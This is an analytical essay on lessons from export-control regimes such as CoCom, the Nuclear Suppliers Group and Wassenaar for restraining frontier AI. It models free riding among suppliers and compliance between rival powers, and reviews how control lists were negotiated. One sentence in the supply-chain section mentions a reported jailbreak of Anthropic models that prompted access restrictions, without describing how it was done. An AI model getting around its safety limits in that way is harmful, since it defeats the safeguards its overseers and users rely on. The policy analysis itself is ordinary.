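# Lessons from multilateral export-control regimes for restraining frontier AI across rival blocs

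## Export-control regimes and the AI supply chain

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments use such controls mainly for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A buyer refused in one country can often try another, so since 1949 supplier states have formed groups, called regimes, to coordinate their controls. Through CoCom, a Cold War committee, the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, the United States, Russia and China jointly restrict what others can buy. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used for artificial intelligence and the machines that make them, chiefly to slow China's progress. Some researchers have proposed borrowing from the nuclear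 regimes to set international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

### How a control works

A licence permits the export of a particular item, in a particular quantity, to a particular recipient. The licensing office may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on a control list, which describes items by their technical specifications (for example, machine tools above a certain precision or chips above a certain speed). The dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the broadest of today's regimes, has nine categories, and the United States numbers its own Commerce Control List the same way. Numbered categories let a government write a sweeping rule in a line or two. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), issued by the US Commerce Department's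 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after Russia invaded Ukraine, required exporters to Russia to obtain a licence for every item in categories 3 through 9, which run from electronics to aerospace.

Licensing officers also have to identify the end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the item, which is often not the firm named on the order. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and it added 140 companies on 2 December 2024, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank. Most regimes also expect members to have a "catch-all" power, which lets a government block the export of an unlisted item if it suspects that the item is going to a weapons programme.

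Sending a chip from the United States to Malaysia is an export. Sending it on from Malaysia to a third country is a re-export, and passing it from one company to another within Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) shows that American licence requirements for Russia cover all three. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over some foreign-made items because their makers used US technology.

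Export controls can also cover knowledge. In 2002 the members of the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, extended their controls to knowledge transferred by e-mail, phone or fax. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* gives the example of a company that might need permission to fax a "cookbook" for growing microbes to another country. A trained AI model can also be sent as a file, so the precedent is more relevant to AI than its age suggests.

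### Six regimes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was formed in November 1949 and began work on 1 January 1950. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, it started with seven members, and eight more joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. The Office's staff doubted that a written agreement had ever existed and thought there was most likely only a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow unanimous decisions. A government that wanted to sell an item on the embargo list needed every other member's consent for each sale, a veto that no later regime has copied.

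Members also kept CoCom secret. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that domestic politics might have prevented several European governments from joining a public arrangement, which could also have provoked Soviet retaliation. The United States disclosed CoCom's existence in 1953, but the committee never published its control lists. It closed on 31 March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

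Four other regimes grew out of a different worry, that dangerous weapons would spread to states that did not have them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its members sell nuclear goods on condition that the buyer accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether the buyer uses the technology only as promised. Chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war prompted the creation of the Australia Group in 1985. In 1987 the seven largest Western economies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which concentrates on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km.

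The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, came last, in 1996. It followed CoCom, inherited much of its membership and is often called its successor, but it is a far looser body. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as essentially a forum for exchanging information about exports. Members agree to keep national controls on everything in the common lists, but deciding whether to approve a given sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State" (Wassenaar Arrangement, *About Us*).

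The export-control coalition against Russia has no name, charter or secretariat. In February 2022 the United States and 37 other governments agreed to put similar controls on exports to Russia, and soon to Belarus as well. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* listed 38 partners by November 2024, including Taiwan. A country gets onto that list by committing to "substantially similar" controls under its own law, and in return its exporters are exempt from certain American licence requirements. Officials from Washington, Brussels, London and Tokyo meet regularly to keep the measures aligned, as BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) records.

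| Regime | Dates | Members | Target | Decision rule | Do decisions bind in international law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | 17 at the end: the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | Unanimity, including on exceptions | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975– | 48, including the US, Russia, China and all 27 EU states | No named state; nuclear weapons programmes | Consensus | No |
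| Australia Group | 1985– | 42 countries and the EU; neither Russia nor China | No named state; chemical and biological weapons programmes | Consensus | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987– | 35, including Russia but not China | No named state; missiles and drones for weapons of mass destruction | Consensus | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996– | 42, including Russia but not China | No named state; destabilising build-ups of arms, and terrorists | Consensus | No |
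| Coalition against Russia | 2022– | The US and 38 partners | Russia and Belarus | No joint vote; each government adopts matching controls | No |

As the last column shows, national law binds exporters in all six regimes, while governments have made only a political commitment. The regimes therefore offer no direct evidence on whether a treaty would hold better.

### Rivals outside, rivals inside

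Casey sorts the regimes by who may join. Some are "restricted" to selected states, as CoCom was, and others are "conditionally open" to any state that accepts the rules. For AI, whether the rival is inside or outside the regime matters more than how open membership is.

CoCom and the coalition against Russia are denial coalitions, groups of suppliers that withhold technology from an outside rival. Their members may disagree about how much trade to give up, but they broadly agree on whom they are worried about. The NSG is a cross-bloc supplier group, in which rival powers jointly restrict supply to others. Its members share a narrower interest in keeping third parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. The rival powers remain adversaries, and because the group works by consensus, any member can block the rest.

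The remaining three regimes fit less neatly. Russia belongs to the MTCR and Wassenaar, which makes both cross-bloc groups, but China belongs to neither. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, China has voluntarily adhered to the missile guidelines since 2004. The Australia Group has no declared target and no great-power rival among its members. China belongs only to the NSG, according to the Elcano Royal Institute (2024), a Spanish think tank. The NSG is therefore the only case that shows what happens when the United States, the EU's members and China all belong to the same regime.

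China faces nothing like CoCom today. Lind and Mastanduno point out that it is neither a Wassenaar member nor an agreed target of Wassenaar's controls, and that the United States has instead used unilateral measures and deals with one or a few partners. Bown (2023) stresses in *The Return of Export Controls* that the United States acted alone when it cut China off from advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed with similar restrictions in the months after.

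All of CoCom's members were market economies. Their governments refused licences mostly to companies that wanted to sell, and those companies could lobby, complain to the press or cheat. In a state-directed economy, the seller and the licensing authority may answer to the same leadership, which could make restraint easier to order and harder for outsiders to check. CoCom's 44-year record does not test this, so evidence on members with different economic systems has to come from the other regimes, above all the NSG, which the Soviet Union helped found.

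### Who holds each step of the AI supply chain

The supply chain for a frontier model begins with chip design. American firms design nearly all AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, drawing on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025 at 67 percent, Google's at 18 and Amazon's at 11. China's Huawei has most of the remainder, and its share is growing. These figures count capacity by the chip's designer, wherever the chip is running, so they overstate the computing power that American companies operate themselves.

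American allies have more weight in chipmaking equipment than at any other step of the supply chain. In 2024 the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in this equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each, according to the same American Action Forum analysis. Five companies dominate: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and it depends on optics from Germany. This is the EU's strongest position in the chain.

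AI chips are made mainly in Taiwan, where Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on the manufacturer TSMC. Samsung in South Korea also makes advanced chips, and in China SMIC produces Huawei's designs with less capable equipment. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix, also South Korean, and Samsung make most of this memory, and Micron in the United States is the other large supplier. The American rules of December 2024 also restricted high-bandwidth memory, because without it a Chinese designer's processors would be idle much of the time.

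Data centres turn chips into compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. American companies own most of the largest data centres. China has its own, and many other countries host chips that they neither design nor make. Through remote access, customers can rent compute over a network without importing anything, so a control written for physical goods crossing a border may not cover it at all.

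Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has the weights can run the model. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of the strongest models private. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have become prominent through open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral in France, also publishes weights. Published weights cannot be recalled once thousands of people have copied them.

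The last step is user access, in which people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Governments have begun to control this access too. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing their cyber capabilities and a reported "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safety limits.

China has firms at each of these steps, though they trail the leaders at most of them. Further upstream, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a Chinese chokepoint in critical minerals and related technologies, which Beijing has used to respond to American export controls and tariffs.

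Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three companies. With fewer sellers, there are fewer governments to persuade and fewer firms to watch. But the comparison makes AI look somewhat easier to control than it is, because it applies only to the physical steps at the leading edge and not to weights that are already public. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute, and he accepts that big gains in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case.

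### Two meanings of restraint

"Restraining frontier AI" can mean denying it to a rival. The United States and its partners keep chips, chipmaking equipment or models from China so that China's systems stay behind theirs, while their own companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. The measure of success is the size of the gap between the two sides' systems, and CoCom is the natural precedent.

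Restraint can also mean a limit that rivals accept together. They might agree, for instance, that nobody trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute until independent evaluators have tested for dangerous abilities. Such a limit succeeds if every party keeps to it, including the strongest, not if the gap between them widens.

Belfield's own proposal shows how export controls could help enforce a shared limit. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Several governments had already chosen a threshold for closer scrutiny of around 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) per training run. The threat of losing chips would put the most pressure on countries that have to import them, less on China, which makes some of its own, and hardly any on the United States.

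Even the cross-bloc groups are an imperfect guide to a frontier AI limit among the United States, the EU and China. Such a limit would have to apply to their own laboratories, and export guidelines were never written to do that. NSG guidelines govern what members sell to states without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed members kept their arsenals. Where members of these regimes did give up their own weapons, a separate treaty generally required it. For example, all Australia Group participants are also parties to the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons, according to the group's *About us* page.

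## A simple model of free riding among suppliers

Governments can agree that a rival should not have a technology and still let their companies sell it to that rival. The seller's country keeps all the profit from a sale but shares the harm with every other country that fears the rival. A country free rides when it keeps selling while enjoying the security that other countries' restraint provides.

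Shared denial is therefore a public good. It benefits countries whether or not they contribute to it, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. If the Soviet Union could not get precision machine tools, Denmark was safer whether or not Danish firms had turned down any orders.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) works out what this implies for military spending. It considers two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and assumes that the bigger one values each unit of defence more. On its own, each would buy some. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis still buys what it would have bought alone, which is already more than Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. Together they also buy too little, because each weighs the cost of another unit against only its own benefit.

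NATO's defence budgets for 1964 loosely fitted the prediction. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent, and across fourteen members the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent was 0.49. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share, 7.7 percent. It was fighting to keep its colonies, so much of that spending served its own aims.

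Free riding does more damage to an embargo than to a military alliance. If a small ally sends no troops, the alliance still has those of its larger members. But a small supplier that sells the rival a machine may undo everyone else's refusal, since the rival may need only one seller. The supplier also earns money from the sale, while an ally that skimps on defence only saves money.

### One supplier's decision

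A small model shows how these pressures combine. It is illustrative, with invented numbers. A supplier refuses a sale when

(1 − r) · s · D + t ≥ π

Here D is the total harm to all the suppliers if the target gets the item, and s is this supplier's share of that harm. The harm is multiplied by (1 − r), where r is the chance that the target would buy an equivalent elsewhere, because refusing would then prevent nothing. Payments for refusing or penalties for selling are represented by t, and π is the profit the supplier gives up by refusing.

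Let D be 100 and π be 4. A leader with half of the harm at stake (s = 0.5) compares 50 with 4 and refuses to sell. A small ally with s = 0.05 compares 5 with 4 and also refuses, as long as nobody else is selling and t is zero.

If r rises to 0.3, refusing is still worth 35 to the leader but only 3.5 to the ally, which sells unless t is at least 0.5. The sale leaves the suppliers as a group much worse off, because refusing would have prevented an expected harm of 70 at a cost of 4. When t is zero, the ally starts selling once r passes 0.2, while the leader keeps refusing until r passes 0.92.

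The ally's sale then raises r for everyone else. Suppose a second ally has s = 0.07. At r = 0.3 it refuses, since refusing is worth 4.9 and selling is worth 4. If the first ally's sale raises r to 0.5, refusing is worth only 3.5, so the second ally sells too. Toshiba's sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union followed this pattern. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the company had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

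Lind and Mastanduno also judge that the United States has more at stake in the security contest with China than its allies in Europe and East Asia do, and that those allies have more at stake in trade. In the model, the allies therefore have a lower s and a higher π, both of which push them towards selling.

But a supplier close to the rival may be reluctant to refuse sales. Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), on the early years of CoCom, notes that Norway, Denmark and Belgium were especially wary of the strategic risks of economic warfare. Soviet forces threatened them directly, and Germany had overrun them a few years earlier. The inequality omits the risk that refusing to sell will provoke the target.

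### Paying or pressing allies to refuse

In the example, the ally needs only 0.5 to change its mind, and its refusal is worth 35 to the leader, so a deal should be easy. Leaders do try: Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) finds that multilateral sanctions often result from coercion, with one state using persuasion, threats and promises to bring in the rest. Yet Mastanduno concludes that winning allied support was by far the hardest part of economic warfare for American officials in the early Cold War.

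The leader cannot see an ally's π or s, so every ally has a reason to exaggerate its lost profits, and an ally that would have refused to sell anyway can ask for payment too.

The leader also has less bargaining power than its size suggests. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a large country loses more than a small one by withdrawing from the common effort, so its threat to withdraw is hard to believe. The leader can still apply pressure in other ways. Zeckhauser, looking back on the 1966 model, expected such pressure to work better when the sums involved were small.

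Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, model such pressure with a "participation constraint". A country gives in only if complying leaves it better off than defying, so the powerful state must either reward compliance or penalize defiance. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), they argue that countries respond to coercion by becoming less dependent on the state that coerces them, and that a dominant state can gain by committing to coerce less. A leader that relies heavily on penalties may therefore get the refusals it wants now but face a higher r in ten years.

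The target can also make offers. Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a contest in which a sanctioning coalition and its target both bid for the support of a large third party. They fitted the model to sanctions on Russian crude oil, with India and China combined as the third party. They estimate that the sanctions reduced Russia's welfare by 0.87 percent, and that they could have been roughly 70 percent more effective if India and China had acted on their own account or if the coalition had made them a better offer.

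India and China were buying a commodity, so the size of that estimate does not carry over to firms selling advanced machinery, but the bidding does. A target that badly needs an item can pay above the usual price for it, which raises π and therefore the t that the leader must find. But whatever the target pays the bystander leaves the target poorer, so the coalition may do best to push up the bidding and then lose, a result Morgan and Xia also derive.

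Payments can keep a coalition together even after it has stopped denying the target anything, but at some point t stops being worth paying. If r is 0.9, perhaps because the target has learned to make the item itself, each small ally needs 3.5 to keep refusing, while the joint refusal is worth only 5 to the leader. Paying two such allies would cost the leader 7, on top of its own lost sales.

### Where the supplier model fails

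The inequality treats a country as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company collects the profit and bears almost none of the harm, so without a licensing law it would nearly always sell. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger observe in a paper on whom to coerce that the United States and China pressure both foreign firms and foreign governments. A firm with large sales in the leader's market may yield to that pressure when its government would not.

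The model also holds π fixed. When other suppliers refuse, the remaining seller can charge more, so a tighter embargo makes defection more tempting.

A third simplification makes early defections look too harmless. In the inequality, a rise of 0.1 in r always removes the same amount of prevented harm. Clayton and colleagues' 2025 paper derives a curve instead. The loss that a coalition can inflict by refusing to sell is proportional to

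log(1 / (1 − Ω)) / (σ − 1)

where Ω is the share of the target's spending that the coalition can cut off and σ measures how easily the target can substitute other goods. When the coalition's share of a kind of input slips from 99 to 90 percent, the loss it can inflict halves. A slip from 95 to 85 percent costs it more than a third. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) they draw the practical conclusion that an alternative supplier with even a tenth of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. The first defector does the most damage.

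### How many suppliers there are

Fewer suppliers should mean a lower r. To see how much this matters, suppose each other supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of selling and the target has no other source. The leader and the small ally keep their earlier values of s, and t is zero.

| Suppliers of the item | r facing each supplier | Value of refusing: leader | Value of refusing: small ally | Who sells when π = 4 |
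|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 5 | Nobody |
| 3 | 0.10 | 45.1 | 4.5 | Nobody |
| 6 | 0.23 | 38.7 | 3.9 | The ally |
| 59 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 0.3 | Both |

The top two rows span Belfield's range for many steps of the AI supply chain, and the bottom two span the range for nuclear dual-use items. Under these assumptions, all suppliers refuse in the AI rows, while the coalition breaks down in the nuclear rows.

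Nuclear supply controls have nonetheless lasted half a century, so the table must leave something out. Nuclear suppliers still sell to buyers who accept safeguards, so they give up much less profit than they would under an embargo.

Another limitation is that the counts are of manufacturers, but governments grant the licences. Twenty firms in one country answer to one licensing office. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, makes a similar point about refining raw materials, where the relevant unit is a country with a near-monopoly. Counting governments would narrow the gap between nuclear goods and AI, though it would still leave very few governments at the most concentrated steps.

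A sole supplier may still sell, even though no one else would make the sale if it refused. With s = 0.03, refusing is worth only 3 to the supplier even when r is zero, so it needs a t of at least 1 to refuse. The Dutch government is in roughly this position with ASML's most advanced machines, because its refusal blocks the sale but much of the benefit goes to other countries.

None of this helps with an open-weight model. Because r is already 1, the first term is zero and no supplier has a security reason to refuse a copy.

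### A limit between rivals

The supplier model fits a denial coalition, whose members all lose when the target gains. In a cross-bloc supplier group, one member may welcome a sale because it will trouble another member, which makes its s negative. Limits that rivals place on their own AI development pose a different problem, because each side gives up some of its own progress on condition that the other does too, and each worries about being the only one to comply.

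The usual model of free riding among suppliers is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period, each side either keeps to the limit or cheats. A side gets T if it alone cheats, R if both comply and P if both cheat, with T > R > P. A side that complies while the other cheats does worst. If the game lasted one round, each side would cheat whatever it expected the other to do. When the game goes on indefinitely, the prospect of losing the other side's restraint can keep both within the limit.

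Suppose that cheating comes to light after k periods and that both sides then race for good. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to this one. Permanent restraint is worth R / (1 − δ). A cheater collects T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>] / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

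With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must be at least 0.5 if the other side detects cheating after one period, and at least about 0.84 if detection takes four periods. In the second case, both governments have to care about the next period almost as much as the present one. Faster detection can therefore allow less patient governments to cooperate, if the technology for it exists.

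A government also discounts the future when it doubts that the agreement will survive. Suppose it gives the next period a weight of 0.95 but sees a 12 percent chance each period that new leadership or an unrelated crisis will end the agreement. Its effective δ is then 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836, just too low for a four-period delay.

The payoffs depend on what the rivals want. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that two competing dominant powers accommodate each other when they care mainly about profit and little about power. Here that corresponds to a small gap between T and R. The gap would be large for governments that regard AI as the key to military superiority.

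Trade penalties could make cheating less attractive, as in Belfield's proposal to cut off advanced chips from countries without certified regulation. If a penalty lowers the cheater's payoff after detection from 1 to 0, the δ needed at k = 4 falls from 0.84 to about 0.80. But somebody has to impose the penalty. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that tying trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country wants to take part only if enough others do. Such a scheme can lead to general compliance or never start.

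### When cheating wins a lasting lead

The condition above relies on the model's weakest assumption, that the cheater falls back to P once the other side responds. A developer that trains a much stronger system in secret still has it after its rival finds out, and may use it to build the next one faster.

To allow for this, let L be what the cheater earns per period after detection. It replaces P, and the condition becomes δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − L). The table gives the smallest δ at which restraint holds, with T and R as before.

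| Periods before detection (k) | No lasting lead (L = 1) | Partial lead (L = 2) | Lead worth as much as mutual restraint (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | Restraint fails |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | Restraint fails |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | Restraint fails |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | Restraint fails |

In the last column, no amount of patience is enough, even if cheating is detected after one period. A more patient government would be more tempted to cheat if L were above R, because it would put more weight on the years when it held the lead. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same obstacle in NATO. The United States could hardly threaten to disarm to make its allies pay more, since a Soviet conquest would have left no later period in which to enjoy the savings.

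Much of the disagreement over whether rivals could keep to a limit on frontier AI is about the size of L. If a rival can catch up within months, by copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs, L stays close to P and the ordinary condition applies. If stronger systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a short lead could grow, and L could exceed R.

The threat of punishment is also open to doubt. Racing hurts the side that was cheated, and after a while both sides would do better to restore the limit, so a cheater may expect to be forgiven. Clayton and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a dominant state can make threats believable, even when carrying them out would hurt it, by building a reputation across its dealings with many countries. An agreement among three parties offers fewer chances to build one. The model also assumes that inspectors always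 catch a cheater after k periods and never accuse an innocent party. Under its rules, one false alarm would start a permanent race.

The model is too pessimistic on one point. It assumes that a cheater benefits from the first period, but Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train and tie up a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. A cheater caught halfway through has spent the money without getting a finished system. A limit on large training runs therefore depends on detecting cheating before the run ends, so a four-month delay in detection would be tolerable for a six-month run but too long for a three-month one.

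## Agreeing on what to control

The supplier model assumes the controlled item is already defined. In practice, governments first have to agree on a description precise enough for a licensing officer to apply, then keep it current as the technology changes.

### CoCom's lists and the veto

CoCom's members seldom argued about its separate munitions and atomic energy lists, but they did argue about the industrial list, which held dual-use items such as jet engines and computers. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes three grades of control within the industrial list. Members agreed not to sell List I items to communist countries without CoCom's permission. They could sell List II items up to a set quantity. List III items needed no permission, but the seller's government had to watch how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

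Members reviewed the lists every few years. For the 1979 review, each government had to submit its proposed additions and deletions at least four months in advance, and the others could answer with counterproposals. Delegates then negotiated in two rounds. A draft went out with the changes everyone had accepted, and any further revision needed the backing of two countries. The new list took effect 60 days after all the members approved it. To prepare, American officials asked who else made each item, what its military uses were and whether Soviet engineers could learn to make it by taking one apart.

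The list grew quickly and then shrank. One estimate puts it at 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 170 by August 1954. In March 1976 it had 149. Some early entries had little strategic logic. For example, CoCom barred typewriter exports, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

Because decisions had to be unanimous, any member could block an addition, which kept the list shorter than the United States wanted. GAO's *Export Controls* (1979), a review by the US Congress's audit office, counted 105 categories on CoCom's industrial list and another 38 that the United States controlled alone. The 1984 news report *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* describes negotiations over some 100 American requests for additions. A Senate aide who had visited the committee complained that delegates could haggle for years over the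 meaning of words.

European governments wanted a shorter list, but the veto also allowed Washington alone to keep an item on it. Geran and Weinrod (1983), in *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed dropping the unanimity requirement for additions but keeping it for deletions. The list could then have grown over an ally's objections, but that ally would still have had to enforce the new controls.

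### A thousand exceptions a year

A company that wanted to sell a List I item could ask its government to seek an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week in Paris. They had 18 days to decide, plus any extensions. The United States missed the deadlines most often because several of its departments had to approve each case.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts the number of exceptions in the 1970s at thousands a year. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives somewhat lower figures, with CoCom approving 1,243 in 1974, 1,646 in 1975 and 836 in 1977. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. CoCom rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31.

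The United States was the strictest member, but it also applied for the most exceptions. It received about half of those approved, largely because American companies led the world in computers, which made up well over half of the value of exceptions in 1977. European officials accused Washington of hypocrisy, and as it asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

The approval rate overstates how permissive the committee was, because companies had little reason to file requests they expected to fail, and governments often settled awkward cases privately at a higher level. Still, when a committee approves nearly every request it decides, its list works more like a duty to consult the other members before selling than an embargo.

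One of the most criticised American sales of the period was of machines for making precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno count it among the exceptions, writing that the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the machines to the Soviet Union, which probably used them to improve its missile guidance. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) gives a less clear-cut account of what is evidently the same sale, though it doesn't name the company.

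In 1961 the Commerce Department revoked licences for similar grinders. In 1972 an interagency committee unanimously recommended another refusal, although its members had evidence that foreign manufacturers offered comparable machines and that recent efforts to control them through CoCom had failed. President Nixon then visited Moscow, and the government reopened the case after he returned. A Commerce Department technician watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side at a Swiss factory and judged them comparable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without asking whether anyone could persuade the Swiss to stop selling, and the government granted the licences four months after the committee's recommendation.

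On this account, American officials waived a national control that their allies had declined to adopt. In the supplier model, r was already high, so refusing the sale would have prevented less than its critics thought.

The members could stop granting exceptions when they wanted to. Wallerstein and Snyder record in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed not to propose any exceptions for Soviet buyers while the occupation lasted.

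### From products to know-how

By the mid-1970s, some of the Pentagon's advisers thought the lists covered the wrong things. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy Report, argued for controlling the knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product more than the product itself. A buyer who learns to make an advanced machine, instead of just buying one, can keep producing and improving it.

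Congress wrote the recommendation into the Export Administration Act of 1979. The new emphasis was on know-how, "keystone" equipment and complete factories that a Western company would hand over ready to run. The Pentagon drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List with fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking.

CoCom's other members objected that their governments had no legal power to control the sale of knowledge, as opposed to equipment. Many European officials also doubted that anyone could separate the two in practice. In Washington, some officials hoped that controls on know-how would let them drop many controls on products, but GAO found that others doubted this. Lind and Mastanduno describe how the shift to controlling know-how instead expanded American controls, because the knowledge behind a product serves both civilian and military users, while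 a licensing officer can at least ask who will receive a particular machine.

Such a broad list was also hard to maintain. The Pentagon cut the programme's funding in 2011 and the updates stopped, according to DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine Requirement for Critical Technologies List*. The Bucy Report's reasoning still underlies controls on chipmaking equipment, and it applies equally to proposals for controlling model weights.

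### Why controls grow

Lind and Mastanduno attribute the growth of Cold War export controls to three pressures, all of which they also find in current American policy towards China. One is the overlap between civilian and military industry. Western companies had helped to equip the Soviet Union's Kama River truck plant with machinery that officials considered harmless, and the sales became a scandal when Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in the plant's trucks. The overlap is harder to dismiss in China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" has the two sectors share technology and staff. Many American officials now want licensing officers to deny exports of critical technology to any buyer in China by default.

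American presidents also use export controls as leverage in foreign policy. Carter and Reagan tightened them over the trial of the Soviet dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. American exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy, and CoCom's other members refused to let the committee be used as a political tool. Washington added six Chinese aerospace companies to the Entity List after a spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. In 2025 it reversed new limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals.

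Domestic politics also favours broader controls. An official who approves a sale that later helps a rival's army may have to explain it to Congress, while refusing a harmless sale annoys one company. During Biden's presidency, Republicans called his controls weak, and Marco Rubio, then a senator, described the limits on investment in China as "almost laughable". A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard".

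CoCom's own list fits this argument poorly, since the number of items on it fell by almost half between 1952 and 1976. Item counts are a crude measure, because one entry can cover a single machine or most of an industry, but the veto better explains the poor fit. The three pressures were strongest in Washington, where they lengthened the US national list, and the allies could use the veto to resist them at CoCom in Paris. No ally had a veto over the chip controls that the United States began in 2022.

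### How a computer limit ages

A control can also expand without anyone adding to the list. A limit on every computer above a certain speed covers more products each year if ordinary computers keep getting faster.

CoCom's members disagreed over how tightly to control personal computers. The Bucy Report had favoured controls even on commercial machines, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its allies for tighter limits. By 1983, as Geran and Weinrod noted, the American shop chain Radio Shack was selling computers with more sophisticated chips than most US weapons contained. They argued that such chips should therefore not be exempted automatically. Allied governments thought it absurd to restrict what anyone could buy in a shop, and according to Wallerstein and Snyder, they were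 not enforcing controls on "low end" items they no longer considered strategic.

CoCom adopted continuous reviews in 1985, according to the National Academies. But it did not release some of the slower personal computers until January 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported. By then, Washington had lost some credibility on more important items because of the dispute.

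A limit can fail in the opposite way if it measures the wrong property. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed the sale of five oil-exploration systems to the Soviet Union. Officials compared the equipment's speed and capacity with the limits for computers and found most of it well within them. But the systems contained array processors, which could also help to track submarines. The US Navy's laboratory had seen that use at once, yet according to GAO the reviewers never considered it. The government took another eight years to list array processors separately.

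### Chips designed to fit the rules

The American chip rule of October 2022 had two limits, and it covered only chips that reached both. One was a data-transfer speed of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), which matters because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. The other was a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

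TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

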